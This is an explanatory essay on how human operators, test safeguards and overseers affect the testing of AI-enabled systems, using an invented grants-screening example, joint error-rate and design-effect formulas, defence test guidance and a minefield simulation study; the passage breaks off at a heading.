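# Human involvement in the testing of AI systems: how people change the results and how they can reduce the risks

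## What is being tested when a person works with an AI system

Testing an AI system means gathering evidence, before release and often afterwards, on how well it works and what harm it can do. People give the system its task, read the output and act on it, so test results depend partly on their habits and judgement. Developers and regulators also rely on people to stop or correct a system when it goes wrong.

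An AI-enabled system is a product or machine, including its software, hardware and interface, in which an AI model does part of the work. In an invented example, a city office gives grants for home insulation under written rules that settle who qualifies, so every application has a right answer. An AI system marks each application "accept" or "reject". A screener looks at the mark and the file, then keeps or changes the mark. The applicant sees only the final answer.

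Suppose the office wants to know how good the system is. Its testers could run a stand-alone test, in which they put 1,000 old applications through the system without a screener and count the wrong marks. They could also run a joint test, in which screeners use the system and the testers count the wrong final answers. The two counts will usually differ because the final answers also depend on the screeners.

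The US Department of Defense, in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), allows testers to test an AI model on its own, and requires them to evaluate how it works with its users and the rest of the system. The department wrote the manual mainly for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, as they might for the grants system. It put off covering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, until test procedures for it mature.

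The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by a committee advising the US Air Force, gives one fundamental measure of success, which is whether people and the AI system together do better than the people alone, the AI system alone, or the previous version of the combination. The combination can pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

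### Operator, test safeguard and overseer

An operator uses or directs the system to get a task done. A test safeguard, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car trial, can stop the system or take over from it during a test. An overseer is responsible for noticing and correcting the system's errors after release.

The same screener could hold any of these roles. In a joint test she is an operator, and her corrections count as part of the result. She is a test safeguard in a live trial where the marks go straight to applicants and she is there only to block a bad letter. Once the office has adopted the system and relies on her to catch its mistakes, she is an overseer, though she still operates the system.

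How testers should score a person's intervention depends on her role. When an operator changes a wrong rejection to an acceptance, she and the system have together handled that application correctly. When a person acting as a test safeguard blocks the same rejection, the applicant is not harmed, but the system has still failed and testers should record the failure.

Under the Department of Defense manual, testers evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. Safety authorities must give clearance before service personnel take part in an operational test. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells testers that these authorities will probably want evidence that the personnel can identify and promptly stop unintended behaviour.

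### How much control the person has

Two people in the same role may have very different powers. In the tightest arrangement, which engineers often call having a human "in the loop", the person approves each action. No letter leaves the grants office until the screener approves it. In a looser arrangement, with a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. The letters go out at five o'clock unless the screener holds them back. The Department of Defense calls a weapon of this second kind "operator-supervised": it can select and engage targets without further input, but a human operator can override it.

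The practical difference lies in what happens when the person does nothing. If a screener who must approve every letter falls behind, the letters wait. If she is only watching, wrong letters go out. (Approval has its own weakness, since a person can click without reading.)

People are seldom completely absent from the operation of an AI system. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that even when an AI component carries out a task by itself, people still give the first orders, take information from it and may have to change or stop what it is doing. The department has written separate guidance, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), for systems that remove the human operator or greatly reduce the operator's role.

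### Testing during design and testing in realistic use

Defence testers divide their work into developmental and operational testing. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines both in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and the government do developmental testing to get feedback on a system's design and capabilities before initial production or deployment. The government does operational testing to find out whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, before full-rate production or deployment.

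Testing a system under realistic conditions includes testing it with the kind of people who will use it. In *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense defines operational testing partly by its use of "typical military users" and calls for trained operators. The National Academies report *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) specifies that users should have training equivalent to what they would have in the field. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense also advises testers to assess the quality of training on representative service members, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

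In the grants office, the engineer who built the system knows that it misreads handwritten income figures and will check them, but a screener with two days' training may not. If the engineer takes the screener's place during the test, the office will learn how often an expert on the system misses its errors, when it needs to know how often a screener misses them.

Developmental and stand-alone testing often go together, but they are different. The department wants operational users to try AI components early and often, while designers can still change the interface cheaply, so a developmental test can be a joint test. An operational test programme can also include stand-alone work on the model. The department expects that a model isolated in a laboratory will probably behave quite differently in real use.

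The wording of these definitions may change. As of March 2026, defence officials planned to revise the department's test and evaluation policies by the end of the year, according to GAO.

### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Reliance means acting on the system's output, as a screener does when she lets the system's mark stand. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its output when it is right. Both terms describe what the person did in a given case, regardless of how she felt about the system.

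The Department of Defense defines trust as the belief that a user can depend on the system, especially in vulnerable or uncertain situations, and treats reliance as the critical outcome of trust. Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on the system matches the system's performance. The National Academies committee was wary of the word "trust" because people tend to think of it as a yes-or-no matter. It preferred to ask how users gain "justified confidence" over time. The committee expected users to risk placing too much or too little confidence in a system until they have experience with it.

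Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a screener accepts an automated "reject" mark even though the payslip in front of her shows that the applicant qualifies. The Department of Defense uses the term more broadly, for a tendency to overestimate or underestimate how dependable automated systems are. In the narrower sense, automation bias is one of several possible causes of over-reliance. A screener may also miss an error because the payslip is not in the file, or because she has too many files to review in the time available.

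### The joint error rate

Simple arithmetic connects the system's errors with the person's. Let e be the system's error rate, the share of applications it marks wrongly. Let m be the miss rate, the share of those errors that the screener fails to correct. Let o be the wrongful override rate, the share of correct marks that she changes to wrong ones. A wrong final answer can come about in two ways. Either the system was wrong and she missed it, which happens in e·m of all cases, or the system was right and she spoiled it, which happens in (1−e)·o. The joint error rate R is the sum:

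R = e·m + (1−e)·o

The following two cases use invented figures and 1,000 applications each.

| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate, e | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Miss rate, m | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Wrongful override rate, o | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Wrong marks from the system | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong marks the screener corrects | 60 | 8 |
| Wrong marks she misses | 40 | 12 |
| Correct marks she changes to wrong ones | 27 | about 29 |
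| Wrong final answers | 67 | about 41 |
| Joint error rate, R | 0.067 | 0.041 |

The screener reduces the weaker system's wrong answers from 100 to 67 but increases the better system's from 20 to 41. With the better system, she changes hardly any more correct marks than before, but she has far fewer errors to catch because nearly every mark she handles was already right.

The second case assumes a higher miss rate because people may grow less watchful as a system gives them less to correct. The Department of Defense observes that service members often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks, but how often people miss errors in practice has to be measured. Even if the miss rate had stayed at 0.40, the joint error rate with the better system would be 0.037, still almost twice the system's own.

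The general condition follows from asking when the pair beats the system alone, that is, when R < e:

e·m + (1−e)·o < e

Subtracting e·m from both sides and turning the inequality round gives

e(1−m) > (1−e)o

The left side is the errors the person removes, and the right side is the errors she adds. Solving for e gives the break-even point, e = o/(1−m+o). For a screener with m = 0.40 and o = 0.03, it is about 0.048. If her two rates stay the same, she improves any system with an error rate above that and makes any system below it worse.

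Whether the screener should stay involved also depends on what the pair is compared with. Suppose that a screener working without AI would get 80 of the 1,000 applications wrong. The pair with the weaker system gets 67 wrong, which is fewer than either the person or that system alone. The pair with the better system gets 41 wrong, which is fewer than the person alone or the previous pair, so it succeeds on two of the National Academies' three comparisons. It fails the third because the better system alone would make half as many errors as the pair.

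The equation also shows why calibrated trust can be misleading as a test measure. A screener who knows that the weaker system is right 90 percent of the time might accept 90 percent of its marks, chosen at random. Her overall reliance would match the system's performance exactly, but her miss rate would be 0.90 and her wrongful override rate 0.10. This makes R = 0.18, nearly double the system's own error rate. Reliance has to depend on whether the system is right in each case, and average reliance does not measure this.

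For the same reason, testers need more than the final score. An R of 0.067 with the weaker system could come from m = 0.40 and o = 0.03, or from m = 0.13 and o = 0.06. The first screener misses too many of the system's errors, while the second catches most of them but changes too many correct marks, so they need different training. To tell them apart, testers have to keep the system's original mark as well as the final answer.

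The formula gives every error the same weight, but an office might care much more about refusing a family that qualifies than about paying one that does not. With the better system, the screener corrects 8 errors and adds about 29, so she still reduces the total harm if each error she catches would do more than about 3.7 times the harm of each one she adds. The formula also treats e as fixed before the person arrives. That is reasonable for the grants system, which receives the same files whoever is on duty, but less so for a system whose output depends on what the operator asks. The values of m and o can also shift with the interface, the workload and the system's track record, so testers cannot safely carry them over from an old system to a new one.

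Test planners draw different conclusions from this. Some would test the system without its operators, so that its faults aren't confused with the effects of an operator's skill or carelessness. Advocates of testing the system and its operators together answer that their combined performance is what matters in use, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, has cautioned that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance. Others value people chiefly as a safeguard, since someone with the power to stop a system may prevent harm that its designers did not foresee. Sceptics reply that people miss too many errors for this to be safe, and that the promise of a human check can make a system look fit for release when it is not.

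## The case for testing the AI system without its operators

If the grants office runs its 1,000 old applications through the system with no screener present, every wrong answer comes from the system. Testers can give the same files to next month's version and compare the results. They can also add 100,000 more files without asking anyone to read them, if the office already knows the right answers for those files.

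### Tracing a failure to the system

To fix the grants system, an engineer needs to know which of its marks were wrong. Testing the system together with its operators shows this only if the testers keep the system's original marks. With a chatbot, even the original answers may not be enough, because they depend on how the user asked the questions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) repeats a warning from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that testers' expertise is hard to standardise. This makes it harder to establish what caused a result or to compare studies. The paper adds hazards specific to AI: a developer may update the model halfway through a study, and participants who should be working without AI may use it anyway.

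The Department of Defense, drawing on frameworks from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, tells testers to make sure that an AI component has completed stand-alone testing, including tests with realistic input data, before anyone integrates it into a larger system. Engineers who already know how the component behaves can make informed adjustments when something goes wrong during integration. If they retrain the component, they should test it again.

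A test without operators can still give a wrong result if the test itself is faulty. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems that use software tools to do multi-step work, describes one such case. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the computations in research papers. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and gave the model less restrictive supporting software, it scored 95 percent. The first score badly understated the model's ability, but the team could correct it by running the test again. If the test had used human participants, the team might have had to recruit new ones.

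### Repeating a test exactly

A screener who rereads the same stored application may remember it, or may have learned to distrust the system since the first reading. Repeating a joint test with the same people therefore makes it a somewhat different test, and new people bring differences of their own. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using one.

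Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so Anthropic advises testers to run each task several times, starting from a clean environment each time. If an agent succeeds on 75 percent of its attempts at a task, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. The chance of repeated success matters to an office whose applicants all expect a correct answer.

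Tiny changes in input can also change a machine-learning model's output sharply. The Department of Defense warns that testers may therefore be unable to recreate a test's conditions closely enough to reproduce its result. Testers can largely avoid this problem by using stored inputs. For example, they can replay a camera recording pixel for pixel, whereas the light would be slightly different if they drove past the same tree again.

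Repetition is most useful when the system keeps changing. Anthropic recommends keeping a set of tasks that the agent already passes nearly 100 percent of the time, so that a drop in the pass rate after any revision shows that something has broken. An office that revises its system every week could hardly bring in twenty screeners to test each revision.

Reusing a test also has a drawback, because a model may have seen the questions in training and answer them from memory. One remedy is to withhold the test data from the models until the test, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

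### Covering more conditions than people can sit through

In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense lists some of the conditions a driverless vehicle may meet: weather, terrain, pedestrians, wildlife, enemy action, and varying numbers of friendly units. It estimates that the possible combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Testing one combination many times shows how much the system's behavior varies under those conditions, but very little about how it behaves under the others.

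Testing a billion conditions at one minute each would take a person working 2,000 hours a year more than 8,000 years. The department expects faster-than-real-time simulations to examine an autonomous system's functions over trillions of scenarios.

Aircraft testers can manage with far fewer conditions because they know from physics where behaviour may change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. For most machine-learning systems, according to the Department of Defense, no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur, and unacceptable results may be scattered across the whole range of conditions. Testers who try a few conditions and assume smooth behaviour in between will tend to overestimate how predictable the system is. The department suggests automated searches for the worst cases, in which the result of each test determines the next input. Such a search needs a trustworthy simulation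 and can take many more attempts than an operator would tolerate.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that methods that examine huge numbers of circumstances rely on simplifying assumptions that make them less accurate, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and narrow. It recommends starting with large batches of tests on isolated components, such as a target detector and its camera. Testers then use the results to choose conditions for the expensive tests, leaving out those in which they already know that the system will fail or easily succeed. When the results of a more accurate test contradict those of the large batch, the cause is usually a flaw in the batch's assumptions or models, which testers should fix before running the batch again.

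### What people cost, and how little extra trials can add

Finding suitable people is slow. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts more than the internet did with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable teams.

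Paying participants can also cost far more than computing. For a proposed study with 750 participants, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) budgets $9,000 to $11,250 to pay each person for an hour and $200 to $400 to run the models.

Researchers short of money or time may recruit fewer people, or whoever is available. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) acknowledges that the results of its randomised study could have been biased because all five participants were co-authors of the paper. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, cautions that AI company employees may have more technical skill than many of the relevant attackers.

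Operators also create a statistical problem, because a screener who runs fifty trials brings the same habits to each one, which makes the results resemble each other. Let k be the number of trials per operator, σ² the variance of a single trial and ρ the correlation between two trials by the same operator. If ρ is 0, an operator's trials are no more alike than trials by different people, and if ρ is 1, they all give the same result.

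The variance of the sum of her k trials is kσ² + k(k−1)ρσ². The second term is there because each trial is correlated with the k−1 others. Dividing by k² gives the variance of her average:

(σ²/k) · [1 + (k−1)ρ]

With N trials in all, there are N/k operators. Averaging over them, on the assumption that they work independently, gives a variance of (σ²/N) · [1 + (k−1)ρ]. N independent trials would have given σ²/N. The bracket, which statisticians call the design effect, is thus the factor by which the resemblance inflates the variance, and the effective sample is

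N / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Suppose the grants office recruits 20 screeners, gives each 50 different files, and finds that ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 trials carry about as much information as 93 independent ones. These figures are invented, as are the alternatives below, which all use ρ = 0.2.

| Screeners | Files each | Total trials | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
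| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | about 93 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | about 96 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | about 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling the number of files that the same 20 screeners read adds almost no information. However many files one screener reads, her trials are worth at most 1/ρ independent trials, which is five here, so the trials of all 20 are worth at most 100. To get more information, the office has to find more screeners, who are the expensive part of the test.

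Suppose the joint error rate in this test is 6.7 percent, the figure for the weaker system in the earlier example. With 1,000 independent trials, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 5 to 8 percent. With 93 independent trials, it would run from roughly 2 to 12 percent, which includes the system's 10 percent error rate when it works alone, so even after 1,000 trials the office could not be confident that its screeners were helping. The system's own marks do not have this problem, because each of the 1,000 marks is on a different file.

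A correlation of 0.2 is on the high side. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2 in practice, though the range is very wide. At 0.05, the same test would give as much information as about 290 independent trials. The office would have to measure the correlation for screeners.

Repeated tests without people can also be correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when language models rated the same items ten times each, the ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A tester who runs one application through the grants system ten times may therefore learn little more than from the first run. But a new application costs her almost nothing, while a new screener has to be recruited, trained and paid.

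### How simulated users work

Some AI systems can't do their job without a person to talk to, and a fixed list of prompts is a poor substitute for that person. In the model tests of a pilot by NIST (2025), one of the prepared prompts for a meal-planning chatbot was "Hmmm … I was expecting some cheese in the ingredients." Because testers write such prompts in advance, the chatbot receives this complaint even if its recipe already includes cheese.

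A simulated user is a program, usually a second language model, that plays the part of the person using the system and can respond to what the system writes. Suppose the grants office adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions and books home surveys. A test might go as follows.

1. **Persona.** The tester writes instructions for the second model. It is to play a retired man who is impatient with forms, knows his pension to the nearest pound and will mention his lodger only if the chatbot asks about other income.
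2. **Task.** She gives him a goal, which is to book a survey if he qualifies. She also loads his records into a fresh copy of the office's database and writes down what the correct final state would be.
3. **Conversation.** The second model writes an opening message. The chatbot replies, looks up records if it needs to, and the exchange continues until the man has what he wants, gives up or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
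4. **Scoring.** A program checks whether the database now holds the right booking, since the chatbot may have claimed to make one without doing so. Another model can grade the tone against written criteria, preferably after the tester has compared its grades with those of human experts.

The tester then repeats the conversation several times and moves on to other personas. If one reply looks doubtful, she can freeze the conversation just before it and rerun that turn. *how to do agentic evals*, a personal newsletter, describes rerunning a turn fifty times to see how much the answers varied. Anthropic cites two benchmarks built on simulated users, τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which cover tasks such as retail support and airline booking.

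Simulated users appeal to testers who want to test a chatbot in conversation but cannot afford a panel of people. The chatbot has to handle misunderstandings and follow-up questions, and the tester can keep the persona and the model version fixed while running many conversations.

Using a second model to play the applicants loses some of the advantages of stand-alone tests. If the second model leaves out a fact about the applicant, such as that they have a lodger, the chatbot may fail because of that omission, so someone has to read the transcripts. And when one model plays every applicant, the conversations may resemble each other, much as one operator's trials do. Only a comparison with real people can show how closely the simulated users match them.

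### A gate to pass

The main objection to testing an AI system without its operators is that people will use it, and a score obtained without them is weak evidence of how it will perform in use. NIST calls static benchmark datasets only "loose proxies" for the way people interact with AI. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they don't match how people really use a system.

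Defenders of stand-alone testing can accept this and reply that the test's purpose is to decide which systems go on to a more realistic test. A system that fails should be repaired first. If a grants system marks 30 percent of applications wrongly, testing it with twenty screeners for a week is not a good use of their time, however well they might have worked with it.

The reply has some support in the formula for the joint error rate, which can be rewritten as

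R = o + e(m−o)

If the miss rate m is greater than the wrongful override rate o, and both stay the same from one system to another, the joint error rate R rises and falls with the system's error rate e. For the screener with m = 0.40 and o = 0.03, each percentage point cut from e lowers R by 0.37 of a percentage point. In that case, a gate that rejects systems with a high e rejects the ones that would perform worst when she uses them.

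The reply fails when m depends on the kind of error a system makes. In an invented example, an office admits only systems with an error rate of 6 percent or less. The first system gets 5 percent of applications wrong, but its errors look plausible and screeners miss 80 percent of them. The second gets 8 percent wrong, but its errors are obvious and screeners miss only 30 percent. With o at 0.03 for both, 1,000 applications end with about 69 wrong answers under the first system and about 52 under the second, so the office admits the system that leads to more wrong answers and rejects the other.

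Testing the model alone also fails when the effect to be measured exists only if a person takes part. The weapons study tested whether people with the model did better than people with the internet. A poor score by the model alone might suggest that it could offer little help, but a good score would not show whether people did better with it, because they may not know what to ask or how to use the answer.

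The most common failure may be that the office's system passes the test without operators and the office never runs the second test, which includes them. The first result is then treated as a forecast of how the system will perform in use, which the test's defenders said it was not. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation, and suggests that they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Those organisations are also the least able to run a joint test afterwards.

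## The case for testing the people and the system together

The screener and the system together produce the answers that applicants to the grants office receive. Advocates of joint testing want the office to judge the system by those answers, because testing the system alone leaves out how the screener and the system affect each other's behaviour.

Testing people and systems together is an old idea in the US military, where operational testing already calls for typical users and realistic conditions. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force committee's report, the Air Force has traditionally begun operational testing only after a system has passed developmental testing. The committee concluded that this sequence fails for AI because developers have to keep retraining a model as conditions change. A single joint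 test at the end would evaluate a version that the next retraining replaces. The committee also listed human-systems integration, the work of fitting a system to its users, among the shortcomings in AI testing. It proposed an official to lead that testing and wanted this person to have extensive experience in human-systems integration.

ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?* reports on a January 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security. The workshop's main recommendation was to evaluate the human and the machine as one system. Participants complained that developers often treat the operator as an afterthought or as a limit on the machine's performance. They also held that removing people would make systems less effective. This isn't always true, since the better grants system in the earlier example made fewer errors without its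 screener. But nobody could have known that without testing the pair, so the example still supports the recommendation.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson want joint tests for a different reason. Their position paper calls for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together, according to Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *UpBench*. The reason goes back to *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay about Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes by imitating a person. He argued that AI creates far more value when it lets people do new things than when it copies what they already do, and that technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to pursue the copying. If developers build towards the tests they face, a test without people pushes them towards building systems that replace people. This argument is about what developers should build, so it would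 hold even if stand-alone scores perfectly predicted performance in use, and it gives no evidence that joint tests predict that performance better.

### How operators change what the system does

An operator often chooses what goes into a system. Suppose each screener decides which documents to scan. A screener who scans only the latest payslip will get different marks from the same model than one who scans a year of payslips.

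A screener may also decide when to use the system. In another invented example, 200 of the office's 1,000 applications are handwritten. The system marks 30 percent of the handwritten applications wrongly and 5 percent of the typed ones. A screener working alone gets 8 percent of both kinds wrong.

| Who handles which files | Handwritten files wrong | Typed files wrong | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
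| System handles all | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Screener handles all | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Screener takes handwritten, system takes typed | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Screener takes typed, system takes handwritten | 60 | 64 | 124 |

A screener who knows that the system is weak on handwritten files will read them herself. Another may find handwriting tedious and leave those files to the system. The office gets 56 wrong answers with the first screener and 124 with the second, even though the system is the same and the screeners are equally accurate.

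More generally, let wᵢ be the share of files of kind i, hᵢ the person's error rate on them and aᵢ the system's. If each kind of file goes to whichever of the two handles it better, the overall error rate is Σ wᵢ·min(hᵢ, aᵢ), which can't be higher than either one's rate alone, and if each kind goes to the worse of the two, it is Σ wᵢ·max(hᵢ, aᵢ), which can't be lower. Dividing the task can therefore produce an error rate below or above both stand-alone rates. Testers could calculate that rate from stand-alone scores for each kind of file, but only if they knew how operators would divide the work.

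Thresholds raise a similar difficulty. If the grants system rates each applicant's chance of qualifying from 0 to 100, a screener who raises the threshold for acceptance from 50 to 70 will prevent some wrong acceptances and cause some wrong rejections. A stand-alone test can measure both kinds of error at every threshold, but it cannot predict which threshold she will choose after her manager complains about overpayments.

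A screener who overrides a mark affects only that application, but in a task with successive steps, an override also changes what the system handles next. If a person sends a vehicle down a different road, its camera records different ground. Overrides can also affect later versions of the model. The National Academies committee notes that some self-driving systems selectively record data on disagreements between the AI and the driver, which developers use to improve the system.

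Operators also find uses that nobody planned. *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, a dissertation by Aditya Singh of George Washington University, examines how the military services modified a single aircraft, the C-130, for many missions, and how they modified many platforms for close air support in Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq. Singh found that spare capacity in a design, together with changes in how operators used it, can contribute more to unexpected adaptation than interchangeable parts.

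Those cases concern conventional equipment, but a screener could do something similar with the grants system. She might use its marks to sort her queue and leave the likely rejections until Friday. Families whom the system wrongly marked "reject" would wait longest, even if she corrected every error. A test that counted only wrong answers would miss the delay.

### How the system changes the operator's work

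The Department of Defense advises testers to consider how anything that affects the system also affects its user, and vice versa. Workload is an obvious example. Suppose the grants system decides most applications itself and refers the uncertain ones to a screener. On a normal day it refers 10 percent of 400 applications, so she has 40 files and 12 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Then the office introduces a form that the system reads badly, and referrals rise to 30 percent. She now has 120 files and only four minutes for each, at a time when more decisions depend on her.

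People also see different files when they work with the system. A screener might get 6 percent of easy files wrong and 26 percent of hard ones. If one file in ten is hard, her average error rate is 8 percent. If the system handles the easy files and refers only the hard ones to her, her error rate rises to 26 percent, even though she is no worse at the job. An office that used her 8 percent average to predict the joint result would be badly wrong.

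### A minefield simulation

How much these effects matter depends on how an organisation divides the work. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) compared ways of dividing one job while holding the technology's performance constant.

In the simulation, a driverless ground vehicle crosses a mined area on a network of roads. A drone scans the road ahead. Either the human or the AI classifies the footage as clear or not clear and gives a confidence level, and one of them chooses the road. The vehicle drives down it, and the cycle repeats until it reaches its destination. The vehicle cannot turn back, and it loses time whenever it meets a mine. The AI is fast, but its performance varies greatly with the terrain, while the human is slower and more consistent.

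Singh and Szajnfarber used two baselines, one in which the AI did everything and one in which the human classified every road. They compared these with the following arrangements, some for classifying roads and others for choosing between them.

| Task | Arrangement | Rule in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Human-AI team | Human and AI each take the terrain that suits them, judging by past performance |
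| Classifying | Human approver | Human reassigns the AI's low-confidence cases; the threshold falls after each correct AI decision and rises 20 percent after a mine |
| Classifying | Human along the loop | AI passes cases below a fixed confidence threshold to the human |
| Classifying | AI along the loop | Human can delegate to the AI; a "paranoia" value grows with each successive "clear" result and resets after a mine or an unclear road |
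| Classifying | AI on the loop | AI overrules the human if it disagrees and its confidence is higher by a 10 percent margin |
| Choosing | Human approver, whole route | Human can substitute a safer route if it takes at most 15 percent longer than the shortest |
| Choosing | Human approver, next road | If confidence is low, human picks the "clear" road with the highest confidence |
| Choosing | Human selector, whole route | Human picks from the shortest route, one that favours the AI and one that favours the human |
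| Choosing | Human selector, next road | Human weighs travel time, progress and the AI's record on each terrain |
| Choosing | Command by veto | AI's quickest choice stands unless the human prefers the next quickest, on terrain the AI classifies more surely |
| Choosing | Executive command | Human sets the AI to a conservative or an aggressive mode |
| Choosing | Human along the loop | AI leaves the choice to the human when roads are within 10 minutes of each other |

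The researchers varied the size of the map, the terrain, the density of mines, and the confidence of the human and the AI. They measured performance by travel time and path length, and risk by the number of mines hit and the number of classification errors (false alarms and missed mines).

The mixed arrangements did not fall between the human-only and AI-only results. As with the handwritten files, no one could have predicted the combined result from the two baselines alone. An analysis of variance, which separates the variation in results by cause, found statistically significant effects for the arrangement, the environment and the interaction between them, meaning that the effect of an arrangement depended on the environment. Significance is easy to reach in a simulation, because researchers can run it until even tiny differences are significant. More strikingly, enlarging the map, with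 the density of mines and the confidence levels unchanged, greatly changed how some arrangements performed relative to others.

Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* gives figures for a simpler version, in which the AI needed one minute to assess a stretch of road and the human needed 30. When the two worked together, the human spent five minutes looking at the AI's confidence levels and took over any stretch where its confidence was 50/50 or worse.

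| | AI alone | Human approver | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 75.6 minutes | 101.8 minutes | 212 minutes |
| Average mines hit | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are not entirely consistent. Elsewhere the paper gives the human-only time as 137 minutes, and its breakdown of the AI-only runs implies about 0.22 mines hit per run. But on any of these figures, the mixed arrangement was as safe as the human alone and much faster. Its time fell between the two baselines, but if risk had fallen linearly with time, an arrangement that took 101.8 minutes would have hit between 0.1 and 0.2 mines per run, and this one hit none.

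In both versions, the "humans" were programmed rules, such as the one that raises the threshold by 20 percent after a mine. A real operator who had just hit a mine might stop trusting the AI altogether, or might be too hurried to change anything. Real operators also get tired and misread screens. The simulation shows that the arrangement can matter a great deal if people behave roughly as the rules assume, but it can't show how much it matters with real operators.

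Singh's dissertation proposes using such simulations to choose which arrangements to test with people, and they can serve that purpose. It also reports that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust between human and AI. For those especially, a guess about how people come to trust the AI is a poor substitute for data.

### Thirteen concepts to test

Travel times and mine counts show how well an arrangement worked. To find out why, testers need to know what the operators understood, how they made their decisions and how busy they were. The Department of Defense recommends a framework from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The framework groups 13 concepts by the stages of the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making familiar in the US military.

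| Stage | Concept | What testers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | How well operators can predict the system's behaviour |
| Observe and orient | Boundary awareness | What operators know about the system's limitations |
| Observe and orient | Situational awareness | What operators know about their surroundings |
| Observe and orient | Information quality: objectivity | Whether the information is accurate and certain enough for operators' needs |
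| Observe and orient | Information quality: utility | Whether it helps operators complete their tasks |
| Observe and orient | Information quality: interpretability | Whether operators can understand it during realistic spikes in workload |
| Observe and orient | Explainable AI | How the system's explanations affect decisions and mission performance |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Whether trust matches the system's performance in different conditions |
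| Decide | Emergence | What unexpected behaviour arises when people and systems act freely |
| Decide | Workload | How much work operators have in normal and abnormal conditions |
| Act | Function allocation | Which tasks go to the person and which to the system |
| Act | Usability | How useful and easy to use the system is, in its parts and as a whole |
| Act | Training quality | How well training prepares representative operators |

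The grants office could turn four of these into measurements as follows. The figures are again invented.

To test a screener's mental model of the system, a tester picks 20 files that the system marks wrongly and 20 that it marks correctly, and hides the marks. The screener predicts whether the system got each file wrong. If she predicts an error in 14 of the 20 wrong cases and 5 of the 20 correct ones, her score is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. Random guessing would score about zero.

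The department wants evidence of situational awareness beyond operators' own reports, and warns testers not to commit to measuring it without adequate resources. The office could blank the screen partway through a file and ask the screener how many people live in the household and whose income the payslip shows. If screeners answer 90 percent of such questions correctly when they work alone but only 60 percent when the system has already marked the file, they have probably begun to read less of it.

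To measure reliance, the office can subtract the share of wrong marks that the screener accepts, m, from the share of correct marks that she accepts, 1 − o. With o at 0.03 and m at 0.40, she scores 0.57. A screener who accepts 90 percent of marks at random scores zero. Separate scores for typed and handwritten files would show where she needs more training. The office could then ask her in a survey how much she trusts the system with each kind of file, since what people say may differ from what they do.

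To test the effect of workload, the office could give each screener 40 marked files on one day and 120 on another. Suppose one screener's miss rate rises from 0.40 to 0.70 on the busy day and her wrongful override rate stays at 0.03. The joint error rate with the weaker system then rises from 0.067 to 0.097. The system alone has an error rate of 0.10, so her review barely lowers the error rate on a busy day, which an average over both days would hide.

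### Designing a joint test

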